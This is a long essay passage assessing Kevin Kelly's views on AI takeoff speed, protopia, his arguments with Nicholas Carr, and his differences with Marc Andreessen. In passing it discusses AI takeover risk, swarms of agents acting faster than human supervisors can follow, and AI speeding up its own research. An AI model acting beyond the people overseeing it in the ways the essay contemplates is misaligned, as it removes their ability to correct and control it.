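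Manufacturing also has delays. geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, writes that he believed in a sudden takeoff until he started shipping a device about as complex as a cell phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, a chip warps in the oven, and a boat from China takes three weeks regardless of the customer's intelligence. Making a chip takes three months. This extends Kelly's argument from cells to factories, and it matters for AI itself, which needs many chips.

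Kelly's argument applies least to software, which makes up much of AI research. Software experiments run on computers and can go as fast as the available chips allow, so this is where a fast takeoff would be most plausible.

The evidence on speed is mixed. In November 2026, METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of software tasks AI can handle is doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. METR defines this length as the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

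Google DeepMind looked instead at its own rate of progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the lab had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

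An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an internal measurement, but this one is more recent, and the lab had released several models in between. Either way, METR's and DeepMind's findings are compatible, because models can take on much longer tasks while the lab as a whole still waits for training runs, chips and human decisions. So far the progress looks very fast by historical standards, but it is spread over months and years.

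### Kelly's view in 2026

Kelly has moved somewhat closer to his critics. In 2008 he stressed that simulations have to keep pace with the real thing, but in *Latent Space as a New Medium* he expects AI simulations to "quickly substitute for initial experiments, accelerating science." In *New Units of Knowledge*, he also allows that AI may not be a "normal technology," a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, though he adds that it will always have limits and costs.

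He still thinks the physical world limits how fast AI can advance. Language models could learn from the text on the internet, he writes in *Worldbuilding with Spatial Intelligence*, but there is no comparable store of data on how water splashes or fabric falls. Companies will have to collect much of it with robots and smart glasses, and he expects some to sell these devices at a loss to get the data. At a conference in July he said humanoid robots would need ten years to get past their bottleneck, according to Sina's *凯文·凯利：AI不会取代人类，人形机器人需要十年才能突破瓶颈* (2026).

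His basketball bet with Craig Mod rests on the same view. Mod wins if, by 2040, a team of robots no bigger than professional players beats the best humans in a full game under standard rules. In *Robot Basketball*, Kelly expects AI to speed up robotics but thinks the robots' bodies will hold it back. He estimates that a robot working hard uses 2,000 watts, against perhaps 400 for a human player. This is less of an obstacle than he suggests, because a robot on court for all 48 minutes of a professional game would need 1.6 kilowatt-hours, which a battery of about ten kilograms can hold. His other reasons are better. Robots break when they fall, and one that shoots well must also sprint, jump and dribble well against opponents who learn quickly.

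Kelly also admits how little anyone knows about the limits of intelligence. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026), he compares AI developers to early steam engineers, who wasted decades on inefficient machines because they had no theory of heat. Nobody knows whether today's models achieve 1 percent or 90 percent of what their chips make possible. He thinks a theory of intelligence may also be necessary for alignment, giving AI systems the values people intend, which he says is now done by "unscientific trial and error." This uncertainty undercuts some of his earlier confidence, because if the limits are unknown, he has no more basis for saying that progress will level off soon than others have for saying it won't. And if alignment needs a theory that doesn't exist yet, even a slow takeoff could be dangerous.

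Kelly expects intelligence to be spread among many systems. *Swarm Intelligence* describes a world fifty years from now in which vast numbers of AIs, some no smarter than an insect, depend on one another like species on a coral reef. No company or government controls the whole system. People manage it as they would a garden, by fencing parts off and cultivating the AIs that behave well. He expects scams, parasites and sudden collapses, and notes that no one yet has a practical way to assign blame when harm comes from many AIs interacting. He expects part of this much sooner. In a September speech in China, covered in Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026), he predicted that within five years 99 percent of AIs will have no contact with people.

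A swarm would make it harder for one machine to take over, but it wouldn't necessarily slow progress. *Think Twice* argued that millions of AIs sharing results could do research faster than one. A gardener also has time to see what is growing, but people supervising software agents that trade and negotiate in milliseconds may not.

AI's apparent personality has surprised Kelly most. Nearly every week a stranger emails him to say that an AI has revealed some great truth and has something lifelike in it. He didn't understand these people until he interviewed Anthropic's model Claude for about ten hours. In *The Emergent Self Loop*, he reports that Claude described its own limits more clearly than most people can and kept returning to the same values. He now suspects that it has a kind of self. But Claude would probably talk this way whether or not it had one, because it learned from a huge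 amount of human writing about inner life and Anthropic trained it to have a consistent character.

He defends the idea in *Conscious or Not*, a response to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang had cited the neuroscientist Anil Seth's point that nobody thinks AlphaFold is conscious, though it works much like a language model. Kelly replies that AlphaFold is slightly conscious, and that language models are more so because humans also needed language to become fully conscious. He admits that nobody can define or measure consciousness, so neither claim can be checked.

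Kelly returned to the Singularity in a podcast with the historian Nils Gilman, who published his account as *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026). Kelly told Gilman that people can recognize a singularity only in retrospect. He considers language one, though nobody recognized it as such at the time. He also finds it silly to think that AI must bring either heaven on earth or extinction. Gilman goes further, comparing both expectations to the political movements that promised to bring about the end of history.

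The complaint doesn't fit everyone who is worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction this decade above ten percent, which can leave plenty of room for other outcomes. The fact that people recognize a singularity only afterwards isn't very reassuring either, since they would still have to live through it.

Kelly also told Gilman that every moment on an exponential curve looks like the one just before liftoff, so the Singularity will always seem about to happen. This is correct for a true exponential, in which the doubling time never changes. But if better AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time should shrink. METR put it at about seven months in March 2025 and at 3.6 months in November 2026. The tasks had changed in between, and higher spending may explain some of the difference, so this doesn't prove that AI has started to speed up its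 own research. But the curve may be steeper than the one Kelly has in mind.

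## Protopia, readers and the blog's place in techno-optimist thought

Kelly's alternative to the Singularity is protopia, a future that improves so slowly that the people living in it barely notice. His fullest account of it appeared on the blog on July 27, 2026, according to RSS Parrot.

Kelly wrote on The Technium that protopia is a "plausible, desirable future, marked by small measures of improvement." In such a future, each year is perhaps one or two percent better than the last, and the gains compound. Every successful invention solves one problem and creates others, as when ships led to shipwrecks and cheap food led to obesity. But people also gain a few more options each time, such as new kinds of work.

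Kelly rejects utopia because he thinks a world without new problems would stagnate, as nobody would have much reason to improve anything. It would also have to settle on one set of values, which would make it a prison for people who didn't share them. He thinks dystopia is possible, but that people imagine it too readily because there are far more ways to break something than to make it work, and because disasters make better films.

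Kelly says he coined "protopia" in 2011, while a *New York Times* piece traces it to his 2010 book. His date is more likely, since he would have little reason to give a later one if the word were already in the book. The web address of the 2026 post also ends in "protopia-2", which suggests that the site already had a post called "Protopia". Kelly had already set out most of the idea in May 2006, in an argument with a critic. He later told the website Edge, "I call myself a protopian, not a utopian," a line Haldar quotes in *Technium*.

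### The arithmetic of small gains

Kelly is right that a growth rate nobody would notice from one year to the next can transform a society. At 1 percent a year, a quantity grows about 2.7-fold in one century and 20-fold in three. At 2 percent, it grows about 7-fold in one century and 380-fold in three.

But a 1 percent annual rate of improvement can't have held for most of history. Over a thousand years it would compound to a factor of about 21,000, which is implausibly large. Kelly himself said in Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, a 2023 interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, that living standards were flat until about 300 years ago, when the scientific method started to raise them. So protopia depends on the coming centuries being like the last three rather than the earlier ones.

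Kelly also describes the 1 percent inconsistently. He says at one point that the world gets 1 or 2 percent better each year, and at another that people create 1 percent more than they destroy, which could be much slower. If people destroyed a tenth of what they had each year and created 1 percent more than they destroyed, the net gain would be 0.1 percent a year. Doubling would then take about 700 years, compared with 70 at 1 percent a year.

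He also says the world could be 49 percent bad and 51 percent good. If the good share rose by one point a year, it would reach 100 percent in 49 years, which is the utopia he considers impossible. If the shares stay the same while everything grows by 1 percent a year, the good and bad parts both become 2.7 times as large in a century.

A margin this small is hard to verify. Cook (2018), in *Technological optimism*, describes Kelly's view as perhaps ten steps forward and nine back. If someone overcounted the forward steps by about 5 percent and undercounted the backward ones by as much, the true gain would be about zero. Kelly admits that the difference is visible only in retrospect, yet he says that people steer by measuring benefits and harms as they go. People can do that for a single technology, but they can't tell in the same way whether the whole world is moving forward this year.

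### When the compounding stops

Kelly concedes that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear world war. At 1 percent growth a year, losing half of everything undoes about 70 years of gains, and losing 90 percent undoes about 230. If 90 percent losses came more often than once every 230 years on average, there would be no long-run progress.

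No growth rate makes up for extinction, but survivors of a lesser disaster can rebuild faster than their ancestors built, provided they keep the knowledge. West Germany and Japan were prosperous again within about two decades of the Second World War. In his prompts for long-term thinking, Kelly similarly says the real risk to civilization is "serious forgetting" rather than serious errors.

Kelly says that more powerful inventions bring more powerful problems. He calls AI the most powerful technology people have invented and expects it to create "the greatest problems we have ever had." If the yearly gain stays at 1 or 2 percent while the worst possible accident keeps growing, protopia becomes more fragile as technology improves.

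Kelly's approach to new problems is to use a technology, see what goes wrong and invent a remedy. He told Noahpinion that people can't work out what a technology is good for just by thinking about it, and that regulators should want more than precautionary evidence before they act. His example is again DDT, which took years to find its right use. This approach makes sense when the first harms are small enough to learn from. For AI, it relies heavily on Kelly's case against a fast takeoff, but even a slow takeoff could include a sudden disaster, for instance if AI helped someone create a pandemic.

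Kelly wants institutions to guard against catastrophes and mentions asteroid tracking, nuclear monitoring and climate relief. He doesn't mention AI there, though by his own reasoning it belongs near the top of the list. He was more cautious in the 2023 interview, where he said of AI and genetic engineering that "slow should be mandatory regulation."

### The arguments with Nicholas Carr

The critic in the 2006 argument was Nicholas Carr, a technology writer and former editor of the *Harvard Business Review*. He had already attacked an essay by Kelly on the first ten years of the web. Vershbow, in *nicholas carr on “the amorality of web 2.0”*, found Carr's piece partly justified but unfair to Wikipedia.

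In May 2006 Kelly wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* that scanning would turn all the world's books into "a single liquid fabric of interconnected words and ideas." The novelist John Updike urged booksellers to defend their "lonely forts." Wright (2006) thought in *Missing the point?* that the quarrel was nothing new, since books and libraries were far from endangered.

In *Unbound for glory*, a post on his blog Rough Type, Carr objected that Kelly had painted a picture without making an argument. Carr had seen no evidence that hopping between linked passages brings deeper understanding than reading books through. He also thought that Kelly was describing the mechanization of reading without realizing it.

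Kelly replied in the comments that he had said nothing about making reading faster or replacing individual readers. He also denied being a utopian. He believed that life was improving on average, and said that mistaking this belief for utopianism, as people who see decline do, "confuses a direction with a destination."

That is a good answer to the charge of utopianism. Someone can expect medicine to keep improving without expecting an end to disease. But it doesn't supply the evidence Carr asked for, and people still need a standard for judging what counts as progress. Kelly's standard was choice. He granted that the benefits and problems of inventions might "balance out to a wash" but said the real gain was the growing number of possibilities.

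Language models have since produced something like Kelly's liquid fabric. In his blog post on latent space, the internal map of concepts that a model builds during training, he marvels that everything people have written ends up on a single map. Carr was asking a separate question, whether this helps people understand what they read.

Andrew Orlowski, writing in the technology news site *The Register*, mocked the idea of a wash. By that reasoning, he wrote, the use of gas ovens for genocide averages out against their use for cooking chicken. He concluded that Kelly wanted to avoid moral choices by letting technology take care of itself. That conclusion is unfair, because Kelly supports restricting DDT to malaria control, which is a moral choice about technology. But averaging has the same problem as Kelly's stone hammer, since the people who benefit may not be the ones who get hurt.

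Carr returned with a stronger objection around 2011. Kelly had told *Christianity Today* that people have a duty to invent as much as possible, and "to hurry," so that everyone can find the tools for their talents, as Mozart found the piano. In *God, Kevin Kelly and the myth of choices*, also on Rough Type, Carr replied that progress removes options as well as adding them. Homer composed epics in his head, and Carr thinks a Homer born today couldn't, and might write advertisements instead. Nobody can say whether faster technological progress would make a particular baby more likely to fulfill its potential.

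Kelly agreed that some options disappear and said he was claiming only "a very tiny net gain." He based this claim partly on the years he had spent in villages with little technology, among children who plowed or herded all day and badly wanted to leave. He had met farmers and housewives, "but no Archimedes," on a remote Greek island.

In *Is technology a moral force?*, an exchange published on Rough Type, Carr pointed out that Kelly had first promised something for every person but then claimed it only on average. He also asked whether technology is good if it lowers the percentage of people who suffer but their number rises because the population has grown so much. Kelly conceded that progress in percentages alone would be "not very robust," but he thought there had been progress in absolute numbers too, because even poor farmers were better off than hunter-gatherers. Carr doubted that,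 and said that options are not the only measure of a life's richness.

Carr is right about individuals, but a society has to base many decisions on averages. It vaccinates children, for example, without knowing which would have caught the disease. Kelly's choice of what to average is the weaker part of his case. His best evidence in the 2026 post is that people are safer, healthier, longer-lived and more literate than they were 300 years ago. These gains matter whether or not they add options, since a child who survives measles benefits before making any choices.

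John Danaher, a philosopher, says techno-optimists have to defend four premises, which he labels facts, values, evaluation and technology. Kelly is strongest on facts and weakest on values, where he treats having more options as good in itself. A harsher critique, Velcro City's *kelly's antiheroes*, calls optimism and pessimism equally useless because each applies one fixed attitude to every issue. This criticism applies less to protopia, which involves a claim about history that evidence could support or undermine.

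### Kelly and the accelerationists

The best-known recent statement of techno-optimism is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). It lists Kelly among 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", along with Stewart Brand and *Wired*'s Louis Rossetto. Andreessen credits several others on the list with particular ideas, but he mentions Kelly nowhere else in the manifesto. The listing is evidence that he admires Kelly, but not that he took any particular idea from him. The list also includes two pseudonymous champions of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to develop AI and other technologies as fast as possible, with little or no regulation.

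Kelly and Andreessen both consider it a moral duty to advance technology. Andreessen's "techno-capital machine," in which markets and inventions keep reinforcing each other, resembles the technium. Both deny being utopians and borrow James Carse's idea of an infinite game, which people play in order to keep playing. Andreessen thinks markets are the ultimate example, while Kelly applies the idea to civilization.

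Andreessen and Kelly disagree most about problems. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. Kelly often agrees that technology is the solution, and told Smith that only technology can get people out of climate change. But he also expects the solution to cause new problems. Andreessen says people invented the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and modern farming methods, to solve starvation. Kelly says industrialized farming solved the problems of subsistence farming and then "hatched a storm of immense problems."

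They therefore treat critics differently. Andreessen puts claims that technology damages jobs, health and the environment under the heading "Lies." He says a campaign to demoralize society has used names such as "existential risk," "tech ethics" and "risk management," and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder." Kelly's method depends on people who look for harms. He thinks government regulation is often necessary, although he shares some of Andreessen's dislike of precaution and complains that the first rules usually come too early.

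Kelly and Andreessen also want different kinds of growth. Andreessen would like everyone to use a thousand times as much energy as people in rich countries do now, and he thinks the planet could easily support 50 billion people. Kelly expects the world's population to start falling after about 2070, so he wants economies to get better at improving things without making more of them. His example is producing better wine instead of more barrels.

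On AI, Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" and trusts markets to prevent monopolies. Kelly notes that very few organizations can afford to train the best models. He would rather have "a billion AIs running the world," many of them owned by individuals, than three or four. He also proposes a "Public Intelligence," a publicly funded and accountable model that would learn from texts in every language and be available to anyone at cost. Cheap personal models might not spread power as much as he hopes, since he says they would be about ten years behind, and companies with newer ones could keep their advantage.

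Kelly hasn't been consistent about speed. He called for hurry in 2011 and spoke of mandatory slowness in 2023, so accelerationists and their opponents could both quote him. Other techno-optimists have also kept some distance from Andreessen. Smith endorsed Andreessen's manifesto, but wrote Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* because the manifesto didn't quite express what he believed.

### How far the ideas have spread

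"1,000 True Fans," from 2008, is among The Technium's best-known essays. Kelly argued that artists and other creators don't need a mass audience if they have a thousand people who will buy whatever they make. If each fan spends $100 a year, that comes to $100,000 before costs. Creators have to sell to their fans directly, because they would get only $10,000 from a publisher who paid them a tenth of the sales.

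Finding a thousand true fans is harder than it sounds. If one follower in a hundred becomes a true fan, the creator first has to reach 100,000 people. If a fifth of the fans lose interest each year, the creator has to find 200 new ones to replace them. The number of creators who can live this way is also limited. If every adult were a true fan of three creators, a thousand adults could support only three. The essay is good advice for someone with an unusual talent and a way to reach people, but not everyone who wants to be an artist could make a living this way. When Kelly restated the theory on the blog in 2026, he wrote that creators need "thousands of super fans," which allows more for these difficulties.

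In another 2008 essay, Kelly wrote about "scenius," the musician Brian Eno's word for the genius of a whole creative scene rather than one person. The idea fits his argument that most inventions would have appeared without their famous inventors. An entry on *Kevin Kelly* in the You On AI Field Guide credits the essay with bringing the word into contemporary vocabulary. That is hard to verify, because Eno was already using the word in lectures and interviews.

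A more recent success was a list of 68 short pieces of advice that Kelly wrote for his son and posted on his blog when he turned 68. Over the next few years, newsletters, podcasts and the opinion page of *The New York Times* picked up this list and later ones. The lists became a book in 2023.

Smith credits Kelly with helping to form a worldview that "deeply influenced generations of founders, engineers, and creators." He names no founders, and he isn't a neutral judge, since he calls Kelly something of a role model. In *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*, Leyden says that for 30 years Kelly has been practically the first person he consults about any new project. Kelly's opponents also take his influence seriously. In *the critical net critic*, an essay in *New Left Review*, Lucas includes him among pundits who play "a propaganda role" for American technology companies.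 All three were writing about Kelly's whole career, and much of the influence they describe probably came from *Wired* and his books.

Kelly also has an audience in China. In July 2026 he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where he compared AI to artificial alien life that could copy most but not all human traits. A Shanghai news outlet called him a Silicon Valley prophet in a headline that Sina republished.

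Kelly returned to China in September with a long list of forecasts. According to Sina, he expects AI doctors to be part of most people's daily lives within two years, and always-on personal assistants, probably in smart glasses, within three. He also said that within five years transactions between AI agents might move more money than the human economy.

That would be a far more abrupt change than protopia's 1 or 2 percent a year. The two could still be compatible, because agents might pass the same money back and forth many times without making people much richer. Kelly reported that some heavy users of AI are already 20 to 30 percent more productive but now work longer hours, which fits protopia's mixture of gains and new problems. He told the audience that his forecasts might be wrong and that people have to imagine a future before they can build it.
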